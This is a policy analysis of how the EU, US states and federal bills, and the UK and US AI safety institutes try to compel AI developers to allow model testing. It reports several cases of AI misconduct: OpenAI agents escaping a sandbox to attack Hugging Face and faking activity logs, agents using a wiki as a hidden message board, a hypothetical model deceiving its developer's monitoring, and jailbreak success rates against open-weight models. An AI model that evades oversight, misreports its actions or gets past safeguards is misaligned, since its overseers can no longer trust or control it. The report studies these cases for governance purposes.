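Bloomberg's *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026) reported that Commission officials planned a trip to San Francisco in late May to ask for access to Mythos. Within days, Anthropic told the Commission it would let the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, join Project Glasswing, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026). The two sides then had to agree on how ENISA would keep the model secure, which Agence Europe's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model* describes as the Commission's priority at that point. The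 American export order interrupted these arrangements in June.

ENISA got access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 in September. That was three months after the model's release to selected partners, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026). By contrast, ENISA had OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra within about a week of its launch on 3 September, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*. It had already received another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, according to Newman's *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model* (2026).

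The Mythos agreement was narrower than an evaluation under Article 92. ENISA could use the model only for defense, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*, and did not get the newer Mythos 5.1. Neither Anthropic nor the Commission disclosed which safeguards were on ENISA's version. The AI Office, not ENISA, enforces the AI Act's rules on models. Anthropic gave ENISA access through the same program it used for private companies, though The Next Web presents that access as one of the first clear examples of the AI Act working as intended.

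It is unclear how much the new powers contributed. Anthropic agreed in principle two months before they took effect, when the Commission could already threaten to use them, and handed over the model 39 days after they took effect. These dates fit a company that expected to be compelled, but also one that was slow to settle the security arrangements. The Commission credited "constructive collaboration", but regulators usually say this when they get what they wanted.

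The Commission arguably had legal grounds to examine Mythos from August, because Anthropic was selling the same underlying model to the public as Fable 5. Officials could have demanded access to that model with fewer safeguards, and Anthropic would have struggled to argue that it had never put the model on the market. The Commission would have had a weaker case for examining Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic offered only to selected American organizations in September.

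### Who could afford to leave

Developers have delayed European releases before. In June 2023 Google postponed the EU launch of its Bard chatbot after Ireland's data protection regulator said it had received too little information about privacy. Google made changes and launched a month later. In July 2024 Meta said it would keep its upcoming multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, out of the EU because of regulatory uncertainty. Both disputes were mainly about personal data and predate the AI Office's powers, but they show that a developer may either satisfy a regulator to reach European users, as Google did, or go without those users for a while, as Meta chose to do.

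If the developer with a €20 billion turnover makes a fifth of its sales in the EU, its sales there are €4 billion a year. The maximum fine of €600 million equals about 55 days of those sales. Leaving the EU to avoid an evaluation would therefore make little sense unless the company feared something much worse than the fine, such as the loss of its weights.

A developer that keeps a single model out of Europe is a more serious threat to the AI Office than one that leaves altogether. It loses far less, because it can go on selling its other models there while offering its best one only to customers elsewhere, where the Act may not apply to it. European companies then lack the best tool for finding flaws in their own software, while attackers elsewhere may have something similar.

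The US government can also threaten to retaliate when the EU enforces its laws against American companies. After the Commission fined Google €890 million under the Digital Markets Act in July, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned that it would pay "a very big price", Soares reported. He also threatened "substantial" tariffs, according to The Next Web. These threats concerned a different law, but the first large fine on an American AI developer would probably provoke the same response. The Commission would then have to weigh evaluating one model against risking the EU's trade with the United States, which no developer could threaten on its own.

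The US government could also block the evaluation. If the Commission demanded a copy of an American model's weights, sending them to Brussels would be an export, and the Commerce Department could require a license. Lawyers doubted that the June order could cover people who only used a model over the internet, but treating a transfer of weights as an export would be much easier to defend. Officials might avoid the problem by testing the model on the developer's servers, but foreign nationals would still be using it.

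CEPS argued during the June shutdown that Europe was "queuing" for access to a threat to its own infrastructure, and that Washington had shown it could cut off that access overnight. As an alternative, the Commission was building a secure testing platform with its Joint Research Center, due by the end of 2026, Techzine reported. The platform would let officials run a model safely, but they would still have to obtain the model.

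Exit therefore belongs at about step 2 if a developer leaves entirely, because that would hurt both sides. For a single advanced model, it is closer to step 1, because the developer would lose some sales while Europe would lose the product and its best chance to examine it.

### What is an unused power worth?

An unused power may still be effective, because companies rarely wait to be fined. Christoph argues that platforms which had treated the Digital Services Act as a formality changed their approach once the Commission began asking questions and publishing preliminary findings, well before it fined anyone. AI developers may be doing the same. In September the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had reported another incident, in which its agents had used an Austrian wiki as a message board. The Commission's spokesman wouldn't say when the report had arrived, and OpenAI's leaders had apparently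 known about the incident for weeks before the company confirmed it publicly. The threat of a fine may therefore have made OpenAI report the incident, but not necessarily quickly. A developer that expects the Commission to win in the end also has little to gain from forcing it through all the steps in the table.

But developers can also learn that officials don't want a fight. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a nonprofit that campaigned for active enforcement, told Soares that the first three to six months would "set the tone for years". Four months in, ENISA had obtained an older version of Mythos on negotiated terms, and the Commission had not publicly tried to compel access to anything newer. Each release that passes without a demand for access makes a first demand look more exceptional, and probably makes it politically harder. The AI Office has also never evaluated a model against the developer's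 wishes, so neither side knows whether the Office's staff could find much in a hostile company's systems.

The AI Office's powers are more likely to deter developers from withholding information than from refusing access to a model. The Commission has already sent requests for information, the recipients know that a misleading answer could cost them 3% of turnover, and officials can compare companies' replies. No developer has had similar reason to believe that the AI Office will ask for its weights. A developer that refuses access to its next model can reasonably expect several months of dialogue before anyone sets a deadline.

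## Did state laws create a compulsory route outside the institutes?

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require the largest AI developers to disclose how they manage dangerous models. California's law took effect on 1 January 2026, and the other two take effect a year later. The states can fine developers that fail to disclose this or make false statements. But none of the laws gives a state laboratory or any other government tester the right to run a model.

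### What California's law requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, covers companies that have trained, or started training, a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, the same threshold as in Biden's 2023 order. Later fine-tuning counts toward the threshold. Most of the duties apply only to "large" developers, which had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year.

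The law covers catastrophic risk, defined as a foreseeable risk that a model will help kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of a few things, such as giving expert help with a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without human supervision or escaping its developer's control.

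A large developer must publish and follow a safety framework that explains how it tests for these risks, what it does about them, how it uses outside assessors and how it protects unreleased weights. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, the law sets no particular standards and only requires developers to explain whether and how they manage the risks. A developer with a vague framework therefore makes few specific commitments that it could violate.

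California can, however, enforce a specific promise. If a developer's framework committed it to letting CAISI test every new model, the state could fine it for refusing. The developer could avoid the fine by changing its framework first, since the law only requires it to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* cites a Future of Life Institute finding that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause development if their models came close to certain danger levels.

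When a large developer releases a model, it must publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results, and explain how far outside evaluators took part. It can publish these on the day of the release, so the state gets no warning. The duty applies whenever the developer makes a model available for others to use. As the law is worded, that includes a limited launch like that of Mythos 5.1, a model the UK institute didn't get to test.

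Large developers must also send the state a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from their own use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they choose. This may be the most useful duty for a state when a developer keeps its best model to itself, because the EU's AI Act may not cover such a model at all. But SB 53 doesn't entitle officials to the full assessment.

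The law forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. It also forbids large developers from making such statements about whether they follow their frameworks. Statements that are reasonable and made in good faith are exempt, even if they turn out to be wrong.

SB 53 also protects some employees who report dangers to the state attorney general, federal authorities or their own managers. If an employee shows that a report contributed to a punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way anyway. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal reporting channel. These protections cover only staff whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of serious incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticizes late amendments that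 narrowed eligibility. "Illusion" is a little strong, because other employees can still report breaches of SB 53 under California's general whistleblower law. But an engineer outside the safety team who sees something dangerous but legal has weaker protection.

Only the attorney general can sue for penalties, which are at most $1 million per violation and apply only to large developers. Smaller companies that train frontier models have to report incidents, but the law sets no fine if they don't.

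### New York and Illinois

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, after she and legislators agreed to amend it. She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that they bring the act close to California's law. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeals the original text and replaces it with a version that takes effect on 1 January 2027.

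The California and New York laws differ mainly in who supervises developers. In California, reports go to the Office of Emergency Services, which also deals with wildfires and earthquakes. New York is creating an office within its Department of Financial Services, and *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that this office can write rules. This power could matter more than the act's wording, because as models change, the office could ask for more detail without waiting for the legislature. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that large developers will also have to file disclosure statements and pay fees that fund the office.

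Developers will have 72 hours to report an incident to New York, compared with 15 days in California. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*. The law firm describes the new office's job as evaluating large developers, which is different from evaluating their models.

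Illinois followed on 6 July 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. Like New York's law, it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The two laws have the same maximum penalties, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. From 2028, Illinois will require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, which no other state requires.

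The auditor can see all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of the developer's published documents, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. The developer must then publish a summary and a redacted report, and send them to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general within 30 days, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The law therefore compels the developer to give access to its records, but to a private firm that the developer chooses and pays. The auditor mainly checks whether the developer has kept its own promises, so a developer with a weak framework could pass the audit with a dangerous model.

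### An incident from discovery to deadline

Suppose that at 9 a.m. on 1 March 2027 a large developer that does business in California and New York discovers that an unreleased model has been deceiving the company's monitoring system. Nobody was testing for deception, and the company concludes that the behavior makes a catastrophe materially more likely. In California this is a "critical safety incident". Suppose also that New York's office would treat it the same way.

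| Who must hear about it | Deadline | Maximum penalty for silence |
|---|---|---|
| The police or another suitable authority, if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 9 a.m. on 2 March (24 hours) | $1 million in California |
| New York's new office | 9 a.m. on 4 March (72 hours) | $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat violation |
| California's Office of Emergency Services | 16 March (15 days) | $1 million |

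The incident report California requires can be very short. It must include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened and whether the company was using the model internally. SB 53 doesn't require the developer to switch the model off, keep it for inspection or let anyone from the state examine it. The reports are also exempt from California's public records law, so the state doesn't have to release them.

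If the developer did not report an incident, the state would have to learn of it from an employee, a victim or a journalist, and the attorney general would then have to sue. A $1 million penalty equals about 26 minutes of sales for a company with revenue of $20 billion a year. Such a company would probably worry more about the lawsuit itself, which could make its internal messages public.

SB 53 lets California's Office of Emergency Services and attorney general share incident and whistleblower reports with the federal government, so CAISI could learn from the state something a developer had declined to tell it. The law doesn't list the summaries about internal use among the documents they can share this way.

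### The incident that California's law missed

The attack on Hugging Face in the summer of 2026 was the first serious test of SB 53. Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services testified at a legislative hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local.

This is because three of the four kinds of critical safety incident, as the law defines them, require an injury, a death or catastrophic harm. The law lists unsupervised cyberattacks among catastrophic behaviors, but it counts one as harm only if it causes more than $1 billion in damage or kills or seriously injures more than 50 people. When OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems, the harm was far below those thresholds.

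The fourth kind is a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. It doesn't require any injury, but it excludes behavior during a test "designed to elicit this behavior". KQED concluded that this exclusion covered OpenAI's test, which is debatable because OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, not whether they would deceive its staff. In late August, after Snow had testified, a report by METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, found that agents had faked parts of their activity logs. A determined attorney general could have argued that the faked logs made the incident reportable, though he would also have had to prove the higher risk.

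California learned about the attack mainly from OpenAI and from investigators whom OpenAI had let in. The company limited their investigation to the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although it had detected irregular activity in May. The investigators also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how the company had responded. In the first big incident after California passed a compulsory law, officials still relied on the developer's consent.

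Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local that his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the attack. That bill, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required annual outside audits and a way to shut models down. Wiener had an obvious interest in making this argument because he was running for Congress, but the text of SB 53 supports his narrower point that the compromise left out both requirements. After the attack, OpenAI's leaders, who had opposed SB 1047, called for SB 53 to be stronger.

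### Trust, but with what verification?

Little of what developers have sent to California is public, so outsiders have little chance of telling whether they are complying with SB 53. The Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) receives incident reports and internal-use summaries through a confidential online portal, described on its *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. Its first annual report on incidents, with company names removed, isn't due until 2027. At the August hearing, the chair of the Assembly's privacy committee, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

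Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), in the Carnegie Endowment study *Trust but Verify*, give the best case for SB 53. They argue that governments face a dilemma because AI changes quickly. Rules written too early may lock in bad policy, while waiting leaves people unprotected. SB 53 relies on the companies, which have most of the expertise, to design their own precautions and disclose the evidence for them, and it lets government bodies check their claims. The evidence can then inform stricter laws. They see SB 53 as a first step, and want California to build up its capacity for evaluation and make sure it hears about serious incidents.

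The "verify" half of SB 53 is much weaker than the "trust" half. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the law has no systematic way to check compliance and relies on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions for enforcement. The law's text supports this objection, since it provides for no inspections or audits, and no state official can compare a company's risk summary with the model it describes. Most of a state's evidence for future laws may therefore come from the companies those laws would restrict.

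California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, showed that general legal powers can fill part of this gap. He opened a formal investigation into the Hugging Face attack in August and served an investigative subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). A subpoena is a legal demand for evidence, so Bonta could seek records that SB 53 doesn't require developers to send. Members of Congress had also asked OpenAI for key records, with little success.

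California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI on 15 November. His office's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) alleges that OpenAI misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. AP's *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) reports that the suit also accuses the company of deceptive safety claims. Public nuisance is a much older and broader legal concept than anything in SB 53, and a state can use it without an AI law. No court had ruled on the allegations by early December, and no penalty under SB 53 was publicly known.

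Newsom was also moving toward the bill he had vetoed. On 18 September he ordered state agencies to develop new safety plans that revived parts of it, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) describes the recommendations his administration published two months later: compulsory independent testing, state safety standards, and state powers to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and to limit the use of AI to design its own successors. These were only proposals. Newsom had already signed two laws that set up a framework for independent verifiers and a state register of AI auditors, so private firms rather than a state laboratory would probably do any compulsory testing.

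California's law therefore puts access at step 0 for a developer that refuses to cooperate, but information at step 2, because the company still has to file reports. Sanctions are at step 2 for failing to report, but at step 0 for refusing a test the developer never promised. Exit is at about step 2. OpenAI is based in San Francisco, and lawmakers estimate that the three states make up roughly 40% of the American AI market (Dougherty, 2026). A developer could hardly give up that market to avoid writing a report, though California would also suffer if the industry moved away.

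### Washington's attempts to override the states

The Trump administration has tried to stop states from making their own AI rules. An executive order of 11 December 2025 told federal agencies to challenge state laws that get in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). An executive order can't repeal a state law, but agencies can ask a court to strike one down, or Congress can pass a federal law that overrides it (pre-emption). CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that the White House sent Congress its recommendations for a national framework in March 2026.

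Hochul signed the RAISE Act days after the order, and Illinois passed its law the following summer. The American Enterprise Institute's comparison, *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), describes all three laws as covering transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. This similarity weakens the complaint that developers face 50 conflicting sets of rules, at least for frontier models.

California also prepared for a federal law. SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it, and it lets the Office of Emergency Services accept a federal reporting standard that is at least as strict as California's. A developer that chose to follow such a standard and then broke it would still violate California law.

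### What the FRONTIER Act would compel

In July 2026 Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the most detailed federal proposal, the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). It borrows much of SB 53, including the public framework and release reports, and adds compulsory outside assessment and a power to stop a model.

A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would license private "independent verification organizations". A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire one and give it timely access to the unredacted records, staff and systems that the verifier reasonably needed. The verifier would judge whether the developer was keeping catastrophic risk acceptably low, including for models used only inside the company, and would report at least every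 six months. It would send each report to the under secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer couldn't edit it first. The under secretary could demand extra assessments and see the supporting material.

This addresses the problem of consent, because a developer that refused access could face a penalty of $1 million for each day of refusal. But the developer would choose its verifier from the licensed firms, and a firm that wanted more business might be reluctant to upset its clients. The bill includes conflict-of-interest rules meant to prevent this, and the under secretary would have to revoke the license of a verifier that approved unsafe models. The bill would also protect verifiers from nearly all lawsuits over disasters they fail to prevent, which should attract more firms but removes one reason to be careful.

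The reporting duty would be stricter than California's. Developers would have 72 hours to report an incident, and they would have to report loss of control of a model even if nobody was hurt. The Hugging Face attack would very likely have been reportable.

The commerce secretary could also suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". A first order would last up to 45 days, and a final order 90 days, with renewals. Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day, and deliberate violations could lead to ten years in prison. This power would be a much firmer basis for stopping a model than the export-control letter that Anthropic received in June. It would also apply to a model that the developer never sold or showed to foreign staff.

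The bill would make these orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. That might not prevent another letter like the one in June, because a future secretary could cite foreign military intelligence, as Lutnick did, and argue that the limit didn't apply.

In return for these federal powers, states could no longer enforce laws that impose new duties on developers to disclose information about catastrophic risk, undergo outside audits or report incidents. Those duties make up most of SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois law. State attorneys general could request the federal reports and sue over violations. States would also keep their general laws, so Bonta's nuisance suit might survive.

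As introduced, the bill would override state law as soon as it passed, but the under secretary would have 180 days to set up a way to receive incident reports. In the meantime, developers might have no working duty to report incidents to anyone. Compulsory assessments would take longer, and might not begin until the autumn of 2028 if Congress passed the bill in March 2027 and officials used all the time allowed.

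The FRONTIER Act doesn't mention CAISI. The under secretary would work in the same department as CAISI and could ask it to help write testing methods or review reports. But the bill gives private verifiers the right of access and the commerce secretary the power to stop a model. CAISI itself would still need a developer's agreement to run a model.

### Anthropic's draft and the new Congress

On 16 October Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that evaluators would need no license, and that the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Under the FRONTIER Act, by contrast, the commerce secretary could act first and the developer would have to go to court afterward. After the events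 of June, Anthropic would understandably prefer that a judge decide first. A court hearing would protect a developer from an official's mistake or grudge, but it could delay action by days in a real emergency.

Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress. The draft would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic conceded that the wording of that provision was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. None of the reported terms would let CAISI require a developer to provide a model.

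The November midterms improved the chances of a federal law, but not necessarily of either text. Democrats won both houses and take control in January 2027. Bills that haven't passed by then lapse, so Obernolte would have to reintroduce his as a member of the minority. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) judged that strong AI legislation had become much more likely, though it would still need Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto. WilmerHale expected hearings and subpoenas on AI, which Democratic committee chairs could use to get records from developers without a new law.

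Senator Warner, who will be in the majority, has a bill that would make an NSA review compulsory. It would give the government more access than the FRONTIER Act because government staff would examine the models themselves, but CAISI would still have to ask developers for access.

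## Did public software and computing power make the institutes self-sufficient?

By 2026 AISI and CAISI could test an open-weight model from start to finish without asking its developer for anything. They had the software and the test questions, and they could get enough computing power. They still lacked the closed models themselves, which better software and faster computers couldn't supply.

### How Inspect runs a test

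UK AISI develops its main testing software, *Inspect*, with an outside group, Meridian Labs, and gives it away. *Inspect* supplies the parts that most tests share, so testers don't have to write each test from scratch.

A test, which AISI calls a task, combines a dataset of problems with a solver (the procedure for attempting them) and a scorer (the procedure for marking the answers). To run it, the tester chooses a model. If the model will use software tools, the tester also sets up a sandbox, a separate computing environment where the model's commands shouldn't affect anything outside it.

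In a hacking challenge like those the institutes gave o1, the dataset contains the instructions and the hidden phrase the model has to find. Inspect sends the instructions to the model, which replies with a command. Inspect runs the command in the sandbox and returns the output, and the model tries another command. This continues until the model submits an answer or uses up its budget. The scorer then compares the answer with the phrase. The tester can run the same challenge on another model by changing one setting.

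How testers connect to the model determines whether they depend on the developer. *inspect_ai*, the reference manual for UK AISI's software, lists a setting for the model's web address. Testers can enter the address of their own server and run the test without telling anyone else, but if they use the developer's address, the developer can log the questions, refuse them or close the account.

CAISI also uses Inspect. It ran the software's standard agent in its 2026 tests of Chinese models and adapted a Carnegie Mellon University hacking test to work with Inspect. Sharing software makes it easier for the two institutes to compare results. Inspect also has more than 200 ready-made evaluations. Generality Labs, a London nonprofit, now owns and maintains *Inspect Evals*, a library that AISI helped to build, so testers could keep using it even if the British government stopped supporting it.

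### Computing for tests and for training

Britain's AI Research Resource is a pool of public supercomputers for researchers. Isambard-AI in Bristol, which was the pool's largest machine when it opened fully in July 2025, has 5,448 Nvidia chips. The US National Science Foundation began piloting a similar pool, the National AI Research Resource, in 2024, and the Department of Energy owns some of the world's fastest supercomputers. But CAISI ran its published tests of Chinese models on Nvidia chips in the cloud.

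These public machines are small by the standards of frontier training. Each of Isambard-AI's chips can do about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, and a training run might achieve 40% of that speed. At that rate, the whole machine would need about eight weeks to reach 10<sup>25</sup> operations, the EU's threshold for its strictest rules, and about 18 months to reach California's threshold of 10<sup>26</sup>. Other researchers couldn't use the machine during that time.

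Governments would also have to keep buying chips just to maintain their share. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the AI computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. About 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States, where private companies own most of it.

Testing a model takes far less computing power than training one. Processing one token, which is a word or part of a word, takes roughly two operations for every parameter the model uses. A model that uses 100 billion parameters at a time would need about 2 × 10<sup>19</sup> operations to process 100 million tokens, AISI's limit for one attempt at a long simulated cyberattack. A training run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations would take as much computing as about five million such attempts.

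The attempts are also cheap. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that a 100-million-token attempt costs roughly $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and $46 with the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2. Governments can therefore easily afford to test a frontier model, even if they could never afford to train one. Public supercomputers matter more for retraining models or studying their internal calculations, which requires access to the weights.

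### Models that need no permission

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) is a good example of testing a model without its developer's consent. Staff downloaded the weights from Hugging Face and ran them on the center's own cloud servers. They sent no questions to Z.ai, so the company couldn't watch the test or alter the model. They first reproduced some of Z.ai's published scores to make sure they had set the model up properly. This is close to step 3 on the access scale, and CAISI reached it without a law or an agreement.

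The table shows the main tests CAISI has published, the last of which it published jointly with AISI. ExploitBench, which appears twice, tests whether a model can turn 41 known flaws in part of the Chrome browser into working attacks.

| Published | Model tested | Main comparison models | A central result |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss, Opus 4 | The best US model solved over 20% more hacking and software tasks |
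| December 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | GPT-5, Opus 4, gpt-oss, DeepSeek | 40% on a set of hacking challenges; GPT-5 scored 73.5% |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 mini, Opus 4.6 | About eight months behind the frontier overall |
| July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 | 21% on ExploitBench; Mythos Preview scored 57% |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | Leading US models, GLM-5.2 | 32% on ExploitBench; GLM-5.2 scored 24% |

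GLM-5.2's score differs by about three points between the two July reports, so small gaps between results from different reports don't mean much.

Testers who don't need permission can run tests that a developer wouldn't welcome. In the first evaluation, which used 19 benchmarks, CAISI found that DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the US models. CAISI also measured how often Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with Chinese Communist Party talking points, a test Moonshot would have had little reason to request. The model agreed about 26% of the time in Chinese and 7% in English.

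The institutes can also check a developer's claims. DeepSeek's own results suggested that V4 Pro was about as capable as American models released two months earlier. CAISI (2026) found that it performed more like GPT-5, which was eight months old. CAISI had chosen its tests before it saw the results, and two of them used questions that weren't public. On one of these, in which a model rewrites programs in another language, V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%.

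CAISI combines the tests into one score using a method from school exams that estimates each student's ability and each question's difficulty together. If a model's ability is θ and a task's difficulty is δ, the model solves the task with probability 1/(1 + e<sup>−(θ−δ)</sup>). CAISI then converts ability into points, so that every 400 points multiply the odds of success by ten. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and V4 Pro scored 800. The 460-point difference makes GPT-5.5's odds about 14 times better, so on a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time.

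A tester can be independent of the developer without being neutral. In its AI Action Plan, the Trump administration directed CAISI to evaluate Chinese models, and Lutnick declared that "American AI dominates" when he announced the first results. The measurements may still be sound, but outsiders can't fully check tests whose questions are secret.

Other governments can test the same model themselves. CAISI assessed the next version, GLM-5.3, on 17 September, and six weeks later Japan's AI Safety Institute published its own evaluation. The Japanese institute found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」* (2026).

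Attackers have the same freedom. In *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to get past the model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. They published the work for Anthropic, which competes with the model's developer, Z.ai, but others have also demonstrated the model's cyber capabilities. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of the research group's findings, includes a test in which GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each, using security fixes that had been published but hadn't yet reached users.

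### How far behind are open models?

If open-weight models were as good as closed ones, an institute could learn most of what it needed about dangerous abilities without a developer's permission. By most estimates, open-weight models are three to ten months behind closed ones, depending on the models and tests.

Epoch AI estimated that the average gap in overall ability was four months in early 2026, half of CAISI's estimate for DeepSeek V4 Pro. The choice of tests probably explains some of the difference. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. Private tests are the better guide because developers can prepare for public ones or accidentally train models on the answers.

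The gap in hacking ability between open and closed models has narrowed. UK AISI found that open models trailed by six to ten months through most of 2025 but by only four to seven months in the summer of 2026. In October, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) gave a similar figure for GLM-5.3. The newest estimate, from *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), is shorter for one model. It puts Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the closed frontier and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind.

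Suppose a developer releases a closed model on 1 January and refuses to let an institute test it. If open-weight models trail closed ones by six months, the institute could run an open-weight model of similar ability in early July. By then the developer would probably have released a successor. The institute would know roughly what the January model could do, but not how well its safeguards worked or whether it behaved deceptively.

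AISI treats the gap as time for defenders to prepare before similar abilities become available without safeguards. They can prepare better if someone has already tested the closed model. A shorter gap lets an institute learn more by itself, but gives it less time to act on an early warning from testing a closed model.

Even measuring the gap between GLM-5.2 and the frontier depends on American developers. When CAISI tested GLM-5.2's abilities, it compared the model with versions of Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 with their filters switched off. With the filters on, the closed models would have refused more tasks and scored lower, making GLM-5.2 look closer to the frontier than it was.

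The institutes also haven't made full use of the access that open weights give them. CAISI didn't remove GLM-5.2's refusal training, although anyone with the weights can. AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models and thinks it probably underestimated them slightly.

### What only the developer can supply

A tester can partly work around most of the things a closed model's developer withholds.

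| What the developer holds | What a tester can do instead | What the tester still can't learn |
|---|---|---|
| The model before release | Test it on the day it goes on sale | Its dangers in time to prevent the release |
| A version without safeguards | Try to jailbreak the public version | Whether a failed attempt means the model lacks the ability |
| The weights | Study an open-weight model | Whether the closed model works the same way |
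| The full text of its reasoning | Watch what it does | What it considered but didn't do |
| Training records | Write new, private tests | What dangerous material it learned from |
| Exemptions from usage limits and terms | Run fewer or milder tests | How often rare failures happen |

One benefit of open weights is access to a model's full reasoning. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, but developers of closed models often show customers only a summary. CAISI kept the full reasoning when it ran DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 on its own servers.

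Training records are harder to replace, even for open models, because developers usually publish the weights without the data. A model may have seen the answers to public tests, and private tests help with that problem. Z.ai reported that GLM-5.2's coding ability was between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but CAISI found the model significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on a private test. But a private test can't show whether the training data included, say, detailed work on dangerous viruses.

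A developer's usage limits can slow testing enough to fill most of a short testing period. AISI's published comparison used 70 short hacking tasks, with five attempts at each and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. Ten attempts at one simulated network attack could use another billion tokens, for a maximum total of 1.875 billion. If a developer capped an account at 200,000 tokens a minute, those tests could take six and a half days. AISI had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. At the price AISI gives for Opus 4.6's simulated attacks, the same tests would cost only about $1,600, so a bigger budget wouldn't help unless the developer also raised the cap.

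Terms of use can stop a test altogether. If a government tester asks a public model to attack a simulated company, the developer's filters may block the request because it looks much like one from a criminal.

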